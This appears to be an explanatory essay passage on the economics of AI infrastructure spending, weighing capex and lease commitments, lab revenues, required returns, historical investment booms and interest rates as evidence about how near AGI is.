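Capital expenditure (capex) is money spent on long-lived assets, here mostly data centers and chips. Morales wrote in Tom's Hardware, a technology site, that big technology companies had so far spent more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure and would spend another $745 billion in 2026. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) lists plans for the year of about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta, or about $740 billion in total. In February, the same four companies had planned to spend about $650 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026).

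Signed leases and purchase contracts are harder for a company to get out of than its spending plan for the year. Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion of these contracts in October 2026, as summarized in IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). The total covers Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and includes $1.3 trillion in future lease payments and $1.9 trillion in other purchases. Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its total a year earlier. Meta accounts for more than $800 billion, almost half of it for data center leases that haven't started yet, with payments spread over as long as 30 years. The count includes some unrelated items, such as Meta's consumer gadgets, and excludes leases that have already started and debt.

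Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana shows why these promises are hard to add up. According to 凤凰网's *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal analysis, Meta agreed to rent Hyperion for four years from 2029, with options to stay for up to 20. It also promised to cover bondholders' losses if it leaves early. Meta values the initial commitment at about $12.3 billion, but accounting rules keep the lease off its balance sheet until the rent begins. Morgan Stanley's researchers explain in Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) that developers can borrow against such a promise and start building before the tenant has paid anything. A columnist for Advisor Perspectives (2026) concludes that big technology companies can no longer simply stop spending if demand disappoints.

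The AI labs raise money in other ways. In early 2026, OpenAI announced a private funding round of $110 billion, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon invests $50 billion in OpenAI* reports that Amazon would pay only $15 billion up front and the rest if certain conditions are met, which may include an AGI milestone. By the end of March, OpenAI had increased the round to $122 billion.

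Two other companies sold shares to the public. SpaceX, which makes AI models as well as rockets, raised $75 billion in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. In November, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each. Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) calls this the largest offering in history. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) gives the company's valuation as $1.5 trillion and adds that seven partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of stock. The valuation is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, so most of that $1.5 trillion is not money that anyone has invested in AI.

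| Kind of money | Latest figure | Who pays | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex already spent | More than $1 trillion | Big technology companies | Already paid |
| Capex plans for 2026 | About $740 billion | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | This year |
| Leases and purchase commitments | More than $3 trillion | The same four and Oracle | Over as long as 30 years |
| Private funding | $110 billion for OpenAI, later $122 billion | Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank and others | Partly conditional |
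| Share sales | $75 billion for SpaceX, $81.3 billion for Anthropic | Stock market investors | June and November 2026 |

Adding up the rows would count some of the money more than once. For example, Amazon could invest in OpenAI, OpenAI could spend that money on Amazon's computing services, and Amazon could then use it to buy chips. The same dollars would appear in both a funding round and capex. A commitment to buy chips would also be counted again as capex when the chips arrive.

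### "Nothing short of AGI"

*AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, by Sequoia partner David Cahn, makes the best-known argument that the spending requires AGI. In October 2025, Cahn wrote that "nothing short of AGI will be enough" to justify the investments that companies were proposing for the coming decade. The companies were discussing data centers that would need 100 or even 250 gigawatts of power. AI revenue was growing fast but was tiny compared with the proposed investments, with OpenAI's ChatGPT bringing in about $12 billion a year and Anthropic about $5 billion. Cahn thought that Microsoft and Amazon mainly wanted to sell AI that already worked, but that only the pursuit of AGI could explain how much Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, were spending.

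His claim is about proposals for a decade, which are far larger than the 2026 budgets. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, estimates that filling a one-gigawatt data center costs around $80 billion (Business Today, 2025). At that price, 100 gigawatts would cost $8 trillion and 250 gigawatts $20 trillion, or 11 to 27 times what the four companies plan to spend this year.

In December 2025, *AI in 2026* (Cahn, 2025) predicted that AGI would be late and reported a new consensus that it would come in the 2030s at the earliest. A month later, Sequoia published an essay by Cahn's colleagues Pat Grady and Sonya Huang declaring that AGI was here. *Sequoia's Private AI Briefing* (Beliūnas, 2026) reports that Grady has since dated its arrival to November 2025, a month before Cahn's prediction.

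The three partners were probably using different definitions of AGI. Grady and Sonya Huang meant the ability to figure things out, whereas Cahn wrote of "a new godlike intelligence". An agent can figure things out without earning enough to repay trillions of dollars, so Sequoia's January announcement doesn't satisfy the condition Cahn set in October.

Cahn has since become more optimistic about revenue. In *AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, July 2026), he wrote that AI coding offers a clearer way to make money from data centers, and he didn't mention AGI. He doubled the year's expected capex of about $750 billion to allow for the margins of the data center's owner and the company selling the AI product. Customers would have to pay the resulting $1.5 trillion over the lifetime of the equipment. For all the data centers since ChatGPT's launch, he puts the total at roughly $3 trillion. Both figures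 are lifetime totals, though people sometimes quote them as annual revenue.

### What the spending has to earn each year

To get an annual figure, suppose the four companies spend $740 billion and want it back over five years with a 10 percent return. This works like a loan with equal yearly payments. If *C* is the cost, *r* the annual return and *n* the number of years, each payment is:

*C* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

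With a 10 percent return over five years, the annual payment is 26.4 percent of the cost, or about $195 billion. That covers only the buildings and equipment. If power, staff and other running costs take half of revenue, customers have to pay about $390 billion a year.

The table shows how the $195 billion changes with the life of the equipment and the return that investors want.

| Life of the equipment | 5% return | 10% return | 15% return |
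|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $272 billion | $298 billion | $324 billion |
| 5 years | $171 billion | $195 billion | $221 billion |
| 8 years | $114 billion | $139 billion | $165 billion |

The yearly payment depends more on how long the equipment lasts than on the rate of return. Krishna says that AI chips need replacing within five years, and Nvidia aims to release a new design every year, which could make older chips obsolete sooner. In a similar calculation for 2025 capex, the investor Tunguz found that cutting the equipment's life from five years to three raised the revenue needed by about half, from $180 billion to $276 billion a year. But buildings and power equipment last much longer than chips. If half of the $740 billion is spent on buildings and equipment that last 15 years and half on chips that last five, the yearly payment at a 10 percent return falls to about $146 billion.

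A larger problem is that the companies won't stop after one year, and each year's spending brings its own five years of payments. If they spent $740 billion every year, by the fifth year they would be making five payments at once, totaling about $976 billion. Spending is also likely to rise. 董 reports in *顶尖风投a16z：顶尖人才涌向AI基建，基础设施设计将“推倒重来* that the venture capital firm a16z expects the largest data center companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. After five years of spending $1 trillion a year, the companies would owe $1.3 trillion in annual payments and, with the same running costs, would need annual sales of about $2.6 trillion.

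*A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) reports that several more detailed, independent estimates put the extra AI revenue companies will need by 2030 at $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion a year, five to six times what they make from AI now on a broad count. The two economists consider AI a bubble, but the estimates don't depend on that view, because simple arithmetic gives much the same answer.

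### What the labs earn now

The accounts in Anthropic's share-sale prospectus are especially useful because AI is the company's only business. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. Prospectus figures reported by Sacra imply third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that pace. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* estimates that the whole industry's direct AI revenue in 2025 was only $40 billion to $60 billion.

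OpenAI was earning roughly $2 billion a month in April, according to an analyst's note from the research firm PitchBook (Rolfes, 2026, *OpenAI*). Together, the two labs therefore earn about $92 billion a year, though OpenAI's figure is old and probably too low. That total is less than half of the $195 billion and less than a quarter of the $390 billion.

The labs also keep part of that money. The owners of data centers receive only what the labs spend on computing. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $9.9 billion in the third quarter, or about $39 billion a year. That one customer would therefore provide a fifth of the $195 billion, before the owners pay for electricity and staff. The rest has to come from other customers and from the technology companies' own products. Alphabet and Meta, for instance, use AI in their advertising businesses, where it is hard to tell how much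 of the revenue is due to AI.

Anthropic's losses have shrunk quickly. Its operating loss was more than $8 billion in 2025, the last full year with audited accounts, according to a draft of the prospectus reported in Almazora (2026), *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*. Bernstein and Cummings calculate that it lost $1.76 for every dollar of revenue that year. In the first nine months of 2026, the operating loss was $1.26 billion, or less than four cents per dollar of revenue, and the business took in $6.6 billion more cash than it used. The net loss was $104 billion, but $94 billion of that was a non-cash loss from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments.

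These results would have been hard to believe in October 2025, when Cahn wrote his post. Investors still expect much more. Before the November share sale, PitchBook (2026) calculated that a valuation of $965 billion would require Anthropic to earn $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, five to seven times its current pace. The sale valued the company more than 50% higher than that $965 billion.

### How the sums compare with wages

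Much of the hoped-for revenue would come from AI doing work that people are now paid to do. *Portents Of Doom* (DSHR, 2026) puts US GDP at nearly $32 trillion. About half of national income goes to employees as pay and benefits. If half of that goes to knowledge workers, a rough assumption, they receive about $8 trillion a year. The payment of $195 billion is 2.4 percent of this, sales of $390 billion are about 5 percent, and sales of $2.6 trillion are about a third. AI companies also sell abroad, and the percentages would be lower if measured against wages worldwide.

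But customers have little reason to switch to AI if it costs as much as the workers it replaces, so AI companies will receive only part of the wages saved. Ivezic (2026), in *Paying for AI Data Centers Takes 250M Jobs. US Has 159M*, starts from required revenue of $2.5 trillion a year and calculates that AI would have to do the equivalent of 25 million or 250 million jobs, depending on how much of the value AI companies keep. That works out at $100,000 of revenue per job in the first case and $10,000 in the second.

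On the same basis, if AI companies kept a tenth of the wages saved, AI would have to do $3.9 trillion worth of work for them to collect $390 billion. That is nearly half of all US knowledge work by the estimate above. If they kept half of the wages saved, AI would have to do only a tenth of knowledge work. The amount of work AI must be able to do therefore depends heavily on how much the companies selling it compete with each other.

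### Who is paying for the computing?

Optimists point out that demand already exceeds what the data centers can meet. Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, contrasts the present boom with the internet boom of the 1990s, when companies laid fiber-optic cable that nobody used. Today, he says, nearly every AI chip has a buyer before it is made, and 董 reports that orders for key components run to 2028. a16z had just launched an AI infrastructure fund, so it has an interest in this view. Anthropic's accounts are better evidence. The company bought $5 billion of short-term computing at higher cost in the third quarter, which would make little sense if cheap capacity had been idle.

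If demand is that strong, ordinary automation such as coding agents, customer support and better-targeted advertising might repay the spending without any system being AGI. The technology analyst Benedict Evans told Milmo, in *‘We could hit a wall’*, that people can expect generative AI to transform advertising, search and software without believing in AGI. He also compared AI spending to the $600 billion a year spent on oil and gas extraction.

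Skeptics answer that a full data center doesn't prove that outside customers are paying for it. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic account for more than $1 trillion of the roughly $2 trillion in unfilled orders at the big cloud computing companies. Some of those companies also finance the labs. In its $50 billion financing deal with Amazon, OpenAI agreed to buy another $100 billion of computing from Amazon over eight years. If OpenAI spent the first $15 billion from Amazon on that computing, Amazon would report $15 billion in sales without receiving any money from outside customers. Nvidia makes similar deals with more companies. IEEE ComSoc's *Will Nvidia’s Retreat from Circular Financing Deals Curtail the AI CAPEX* cites PitchBook's finding that Nvidia has backed nearly one in three AI start-ups founded since 2023 that are worth over $1 billion.

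This objection is stronger for OpenAI than for Anthropic. Anthropic's customers paid it $33.2 billion in nine months, while its computing cost $18.8 billion, so it could pay for computing without investors' money. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. OpenAI had infrastructure obligations of more than $1.15 trillion in April, or about 48 years of revenue at its rate at the time. According to Rolfes, its contract with Oracle alone calls for $60 billion a year from 2027, more than OpenAI projects in net revenue for that year.

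Even Anthropic is relying on growth that hasn't happened yet. Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about 12 years of revenue at the current pace. Customers may also find cheaper alternatives. Bernstein and Cummings say large companies such as AT&T are moving more of their work to open-source models, which are free for now. In 中财网's *AI需赚3万亿美元回本 科技巨头现金流压力大* (2026), Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warns that the price of AI output keeps falling. More efficient models make this worse for sellers unless customers use a lot more AI.

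These are mostly arguments about timing and prices. Cummings expects AI to produce trillions of dollars in profits eventually, but not soon enough to justify the investments. That could leave investors with large losses even if AI keeps improving.

### How capable the AI would have to be

For all four levels of spending, the table assumes a 10 percent return over five years, with half of revenue going to running costs. For the larger plans, it also assumes all the equipment is in use at once. The shares of US knowledge-work pay are only a guide to scale, because some revenue will come from abroad or from work nobody is paid to do today.

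| Spending to repay | Sales needed each year | Share of US knowledge-work pay if AI companies keep all of it | If they keep half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 plans only ($740 billion) | $390 billion | 5% | 10% |
| $1 trillion a year for five years | $2.6 trillion | 33% | 66% |
| 100 gigawatts ($8 trillion) | $4.2 trillion | 53% | 106% |
| 250 gigawatts ($20 trillion) | $10.6 trillion | 132% | 264% |

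To repay the 2026 investment plans, AI would have to do roughly a tenth of US knowledge work at half the present cost. Agents that match professionals on 41.3 percent of freelance projects may already be capable of that, although customers would have to trust them enough to pay. Several specialized products could share this work, so none would have to be AGI.

At $1 trillion a year, AI could no longer pay for itself as better software. Grady puts the whole software market at $650 billion a year, a quarter of the sales needed, and compares AI instead with the $10 trillion to $20 trillion that customers spend on services. AI companies would have to take 13 to 26 percent of that market or create new ones. In *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout*, a report from the consulting firm Bain, Quinn (2026) also argues that higher productivity won't be enough and that AI has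 to open up new sources of growth. Growth on this scale would require reliable agents in many occupations, which is well beyond what Epoch AI found when it tested agents on its own work. Such agents could still fall short of AGI, because a system could do a third of knowledge work without learning from experience the way people do.

Cahn's claim is most convincing for the largest proposals. At 250 gigawatts, the sales needed would exceed everything US knowledge workers earn, so AI would have to do much of the world's paid work or create new industries of similar size. The first outcome is close to AGI as OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, defined it to Goldman Sachs: the point at which AI can take on "the majority of the value-added human work in the world".

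Even AGI might not repay investors if competition, including from free models, left most of the benefit with customers.

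## Is the willingness to spend so much evidence that AGI is near?

The spending is only weak evidence that AGI is near, because companies have several reasons to invest this much even if it is a long way off. The money may still bring AGI closer by paying for more computing power, but that depends on spending continuing to grow.

### What the spending might reveal

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, treats big technology companies' investments as an implicit forecast by people with "skin in the game". No earlier AI boom attracted nearly as much investment. The most ambitious project of the 1980s boom, a database of everyday knowledge called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend nearly 1,500 times as much in 2026 alone.

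There are good reasons to take this forecast seriously. The companies know things that outsiders don't, such as when OpenAI released Astra while it already had a more capable model in its laboratory. They are also making financial sacrifices. Lake (2026), in *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI to win*, reports that Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left over after investment, fell to minus $5.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026. It was the company's first negative quarter since it went public more than 20 years ago. The spending might also bring AGI closer, as well as show that insiders expect it, because more computing power has so far produced more capable models.

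Spending might speed up progress toward AGI even if it isn't evidence of how near AGI is, for example if a government spent the same sum purely for prestige.

The insiders' advantage is also limited. Seeing next year's model early helps a company predict next year's progress, but helps much less in predicting whether progress will continue for five years. Much of the money also comes from people who haven't seen the models. Milmo cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that data centers will cost $2.9 trillion by 2028, and that the big cloud companies' own cash will cover only half of it. Lenders and other investors have to provide the rest.

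### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. Suppose that someone who hasn't yet considered the spending puts the chance of AGI within five years, by the standard in OpenAI's Charter, at 20 percent. Call this *p*. They need two more numbers: *a*, the chance of a spending boom like this one if AGI is near, and *b*, the chance of the same boom if it isn't. The updated probability is:

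*p* × *a* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

Suppose *a* is 90 percent and *b* is 60 percent, and imagine 100 possible worlds, with AGI near in 20 of them. A boom happens in 18 of those 20 worlds and in 48 of the other 80, so AGI is near in 18 of the 66 worlds with a boom, or about 27 percent. If *b* is only 30 percent, a boom happens in 24 of the other 80 worlds, and the share rises to 18 out of 42, or about 43 percent.

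| Chance of the boom if AGI isn't near (*b*) | Updated chance that AGI is near |
|---|---|
| 90% | 20% |
| 60% | 27% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 10% | 69% |

The answer depends almost entirely on *b*, the probability of the boom without AGI. Raising *a* from 90 to 100 percent while *b* stays at 60 percent changes the answer only from 27 to 29 percent.

The four companies watch each other closely, so their decisions are not independent and the rule cannot validly be applied once for each. Doing so would raise the estimate from 20 to 56 percent with the first set of numbers. The starting figure can also cause double counting. If someone arrived at 20 percent by looking at METR's chart of time horizons, then spending by executives who have seen the same chart should raise the estimate by less than the calculated amount.

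### Why the boom might happen without AGI

AI already makes money. Google Cloud's revenue rose 82 percent to $24.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Lake, and its operating profit more than tripled to $8.8 billion. Alphabet's president, Ruth Porat, says the company still can't build capacity fast enough. When asked about a strategist's forecast that the boom would end in massive capital destruction, she said it was "illogical" to think that such strong demand couldn't produce a return, an argument that doesn't depend on AGI. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) similarly concludes that the boom is not a pure bubble, because several of the main companies have real revenues and the physical shortages are genuine. However, some of the demand comes from AI labs that the cloud companies help finance, so it isn't all independent.

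Executives also fear falling behind. In July 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", as Dubach quotes him. Porat said in October 2026, "By the time you need it, it's too late." Someone who reasons this way will invest whether AGI seems likely in three years or in 15. Alphabet went on to plan up to $205 billion of investment for 2026 even after Pichai saw "elements of irrationality" in the boom in November 2025, as Milmo reports.

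*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which advises central banks, models this kind of contest. Firms compete for a few dominant positions, so part of what each one spends only wins business from its rivals. Using figures from company accounts and disclosed deals, the model puts AI investment at about 1.5 times the efficient level, or about three times if customers' demand responds less to price. On the lower estimate, the race accounts for a third of the spending. These are model estimates, not measurements, but they show how rivalry could produce much of the boom without anyone having learned anything new about AGI.

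Other investors need only a small chance of a very large return, as is usual in venture capital. Suppose a stake in an AI lab would return 40 times the money if the lab built AGI, and nothing otherwise. The investment would break even if the chance of AGI were 2.5 percent. An investor who thinks the chance is 5 percent and one who thinks it is 50 percent would both buy the stake, so a purchase would show only that the buyer puts the chance above 2.5 percent.

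A company can also spend less than its leader's forecasts would suggest. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted a "country of geniuses" in a data center by 2026 or 2027, give or take a year or two. But he wouldn't buy computing power on that basis. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, and at that rate it would rise from $10 billion a year at the start of 2026 to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Amodei said that if he committed to $1 trillion a year of computing and revenue reached only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.

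The host, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that this caution would suit somebody who thought AI was ten years away from generating trillions of dollars. Amodei said that wasn't his view. By the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $68 billion a year, slightly ahead of the tenfold path. He had declined to risk the company on a forecast that was holding up well, because an error of one year would have ruined it. A company's spending therefore depends on how much risk it can survive as well as on what it expects from AI.

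Sarma and colleagues point out that a few very rich companies have few comparably attractive places to invest, so the scale of their spending may partly reflect the structure of the market. If each company also takes the others' spending as a sign that they know something, all of them can spend enormous sums on the basis of very little information.

Given these motives, 60 percent is a better guess than 30 for a boom on the scale of this year's spending, which ordinary automation could repay. The figure should be lower for data centers of 100 or 250 gigawatts, because it is hard to see what would repay those except something close to AGI. But companies can talk about such plans without committing money, and the plans will become much better evidence if companies pay for them.

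### Railways and fiber-optic cable

Earlier booms show how far to trust investors who risk their own money or have inside knowledge.

In the British Railway Mania of the 1840s, individuals paid for almost all the construction. They invested about £44 million in 1847, when the national government budget was about £50 million. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, calculates that the same share of the US economy would have been more than $1 trillion when he was writing. That would be about 7 percent of GDP, three times the share of US GDP that the four technology companies plan to invest in 2026.

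Estimates of the AI boom's relative size differ. In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) found that AI investment had reached about 1 percent of US GDP by mid-2025, and that the rise was half as large as in the dot-com boom. In June 2026, Semafor's *AI spending boom could end in global bust, report says* (2026) described a newer BIS report as showing that AI had dwarfed both the railways and the internet. Spending grew a great deal between the two reports, but on Odlyzko's figures the railway boom was still larger relative to the economy. Current spending is unprecedented for AI, but perhaps not for a new technology.

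The railway investors included Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill and the Brontë sisters. Charlotte Brontë's shares, originally priced at £50, rose to £120 and had fallen to £20 by late 1849. Odlyzko argues that for years investors ignored trustworthy figures showing there wouldn't be enough traffic to produce the expected profits. In 1855, *The Economist* said that the railways were an honor to the country but that "commercially, they are great failures". The investors had badly overestimated what the railways would earn, even though they were right that the technology mattered.

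A smaller railway mania in the 1830s also collapsed, but within a few years its lines were succeeding, and their success misled the investors of the 1840s. Two large booms in the same technology, ten years apart, had opposite results for shareholders, so heavy investment was a poor guide even to returns, which investors cared about most.

Inside knowledge didn't protect the telecommunications companies of the 1990s either. Analysts claimed that internet traffic was doubling every three months, but Odlyzko found in *Internet growth myths* that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow 4,096-fold at the first rate and eightfold at the second. According to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery*, the error survived because each carrier had a reasonable idea of its own traffic but often kept it secret, so nobody could see the total, and carriers rushed to build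 for growth that wasn't happening. The long-distance fiber networks in the United States cost around $100 billion. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, date the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000, and describe the period's market forecasts as "highly inaccurate".

AI labs are in a similar position, since each can see its own unreleased models but not its rivals'. They do have better public evidence than the carriers had. METR publishes how it measures agents' progress, whereas Odlyzko found no hard data behind the claim about traffic.

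Doubling every year is still very fast growth, and the internet changed the world much as its promoters had predicted. Investors can lose money on a successful technology because competitors copy it and customers get most of the benefit. *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025) cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovating companies in the United States kept only 3.7 percent of the value of their new ideas between 1948 and 2001. A crash in AI investment would therefore be poor evidence that AGI was far away.

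Trains were already running in 1845, when railway investors misjudged the demand for more of them. Many AI investors are also backing products that already exist, but those betting on AGI could be wrong about the technology as well as the demand. That makes their spending an even less reliable guide than the railway investors' spending was.

### Does money buy progress?

The claim that spending causes progress has better support. Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power used to train the leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Performance has improved with it in a fairly regular pattern called a power law, in which each doubling of computing power produces the same proportional improvement. Each improvement therefore takes twice as much computing power as the one before.

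Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what this would mean for METR's time horizons. In their model, the horizon depends on the computing power used in training, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need computing power, so a slowdown in computing holds back both. Because horizons and computing power both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that:

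future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

If growth in computing power halves, growth in time horizons halves too. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. They found that agents would reach one-month tasks at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and that the delay at 80 percent reliability would be seven years.

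Those dates now look too late, because the paper used the older doubling time of seven months. Going from METR's latest horizon of 27 hours to a working month of about 167 hours takes 2.6 doublings, or a little over nine months at 3.6 months each. If growth in computing power halved now, the proportional effect would double that to about 19 months.

The evidence for the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested part of it on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models use the same algorithms but differ in their amount of training. Horizons lengthened at a fairly constant rate as computing power increased, though the gains seemed to level off for the largest models. The model also assumes that computing power, rather than researchers' time, limits new ideas. If AI agents are already speeding up research, as METR thinks is probably happening at Anthropic,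 progress could continue even if spending slowed.

Under this model, progress depends on how fast computing power grows, so even record spending would soon bring much slower progress if it stayed flat. Amodei estimated on the podcast that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing in 2026 and that the figure was roughly tripling each year, which would make it about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At his prices, that much computing would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year, or around a tenth of US GDP. He accepted that computing can't outgrow the economy forever. If spending levels off before AGI arrives, the same model gives a reason to expect a longer wait.

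Physical limits may not come much sooner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the computing power behind each leading model could keep growing at current rates until around 2030 without hitting fundamental limits in chip manufacturing or energy. Experts disagree about whether shortages of energy and high-quality data will then force companies to develop AI differently. Better algorithms have added a two- to sixfold improvement each year, and nobody knows how long that can last.

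More computing power may also fail to supply the missing abilities. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Milmo that if AGI needs a different approach, scaling up today's models is "like trying to reach the moon by building taller ladders". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks progress could hit a wall but considers it unlikely. The test scores so far give some support to both views. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the total on the tests for a well-educated adult more than doubled, but the score for storing new long-term memories stayed at zero.

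### When AGI claims raise the money

If predictions of AGI persuade investors to pay for data centers, citing the data centers as evidence for the predictions is circular. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) develops this into a theory in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*. Ordinary hype concerns a particular product and fades when the product disappoints. "Deep hype" is a promise that civilization will be transformed at some undefined point in the future. Almost nobody can check that promise now, so it can attract money for much longer. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that changes in AGI timelines "often reflect funding cycles" and competitive pressure. One example in the paper is OpenAI's round of up to $40 billion in April 2025, which was explicitly meant to pay for AGI research.

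Sarma and colleagues notice the same circular reasoning, since the companies that invest most often make the boldest predictions. In the Bayes example, hype increases *b* because it makes a boom more likely even if AGI is far away. If hype alone would have produced the boom with 90 percent probability, the estimate returns to the original 20 percent rather than falling to zero, because uninformative spending doesn't show that AGI is distant.

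The theory is hard to test. Belsunces Gonçalves relies on statements and documents from AGI's leading promoters, which can show that the circle is plausible but not how much money it brought in. Warnings can also count as hype, just as boasts can. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggested in June that the world might benefit from slower AI development, days after filing confidentially to go public. Critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing". If optimism, caution and calls to slow down are all sales techniques, the theory can't be used to tell a sincere forecast from hype.

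Some of the claims are also easier to check than the theory implies. Amodei gave dates for his "country of geniuses", and he said he could hardly imagine AI revenue not reaching trillions of dollars before 2030. If he is wrong, it will be obvious within a few years.

A claim can be true even if the person making it profits from it. Belsunces Gonçalves concedes that hype sometimes leads to breakthroughs, and that ChatGPT's success strengthened OpenAI's earlier claim that larger models perform better. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that claim because it needed investors to pay for the larger models, but the evidence that eventually supported it was how well the models worked, not how much money OpenAI had raised.

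## What do share prices and interest rates say about AGI?

Share prices have reacted to claims about AGI in ways that are hard to interpret. Real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation, are more informative. The real rate on ten-year US government bonds was about 3 percent in December 2026, which suggests that investors don't expect AI to transform the economy within the next few years. Real rates are much weaker evidence about whether AI has reached human level.

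### Nvidia fell and CoreWeave rose

On September 8, 2026, the first trading day after Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, Nvidia's shares fell 2 percent. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, rose 15 percent, and SoftBank, which has invested in OpenAI, rose 2 percent. Roytburg reports that Nvidia fell 0.3 percent after Huang made a similar claim in March.

Nvidia's fall could mean that investors didn't believe Huang, or that they already expected AGI and the price reflected it. Gil Luria, the analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra had put OpenAI back in the lead, so investors sold Nvidia, which he called "too big to grow", to buy the companies that depend most on OpenAI. If Luria is right, the day's trading reflected investors' views about which AI company was ahead and had little to do with AGI.

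A share price reflects investors' guesses about profits and risks as well as about how capable AI will become. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, pointed out that competition between OpenAI and Anthropic could make AI labs resemble Uber and Lyft, which earn money but are less profitable than Google or Apple. Fear of cyberattacks or human extinction could also push shares down while AI became more capable.

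AGI could raise a company's profits without raising its share price, because interest rates could rise too. A share is worth what the company's future profits are worth today, and higher interest rates make distant profits worth less. Suppose a company will earn $100 in 20 years. At a real interest rate of 3 percent, that profit is worth about $55 today, and at 11 percent it is worth about $12. The profit would have to be about 4.5 times as large to make up the difference. If AGI raised economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, and the company's profits grew at the same pace as the economy, its profit in 20 years would be about 4.5 times what it would have been without AGI, so the share price would hardly move. If interest rates rose even more, the share price would fall.

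### Why expected growth should raise real interest rates

Interest rates on government bonds don't depend on which company wins. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that they should rise if investors expect transformative AI, whether it makes people rich or kills them. The paper defines transformative AI as technology that either raises world economic growth above 30 percent a year or causes human extinction. The argument runs as follows:

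1. People save by giving up something now in order to have more later.
2. An extra dollar matters less to someone who is rich. People who expect to be much richer in ten years therefore have less reason to save, and some will want to borrow against their future income.
3. People who expect to die soon also have less reason to save, because they won't be around to spend the money.
4. In both cases there are fewer savers and more borrowers, so borrowers have to offer a higher real interest rate.

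Economists summarize this in a formula called the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate over some period, and *g* is the expected yearly growth in consumption. The symbol *ρ* (rho) stands for impatience, which includes the yearly chance of dying. The symbol *σ* (sigma) stands for how strongly people prefer a steady standard of living. When *σ* is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone whose consumption has doubled.

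Chow and colleagues use 1 percent for *ρ* and 1 for *σ*. With those values, growth of 2 percent a year gives a real interest rate of 1 + 2 = 3 percent. If people come to expect growth of 10 percent, the rate rises to 1 + 10 = 11 percent. Economists disagree about *σ*, but the rise is large at any usual value. It would be 4 percentage points if *σ* were 0.5 and 16 points if *σ* were 2. Halperin's rule of thumb is that each extra point of growth adds about one point to real rates. He told Roytburg that the growth rates Sam Altman and Dario Amodei talk about, 5 or 10 percent or more, would "swamp everything else" if they were really coming.

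If investors came to believe that AI had a 5 percent chance of killing everyone each year, *ρ*, the rate at which they discount the future, would rise by about 5 percentage points, and so would the real interest rate. High real rates alone therefore couldn't show whether investors expected abundance or extinction.

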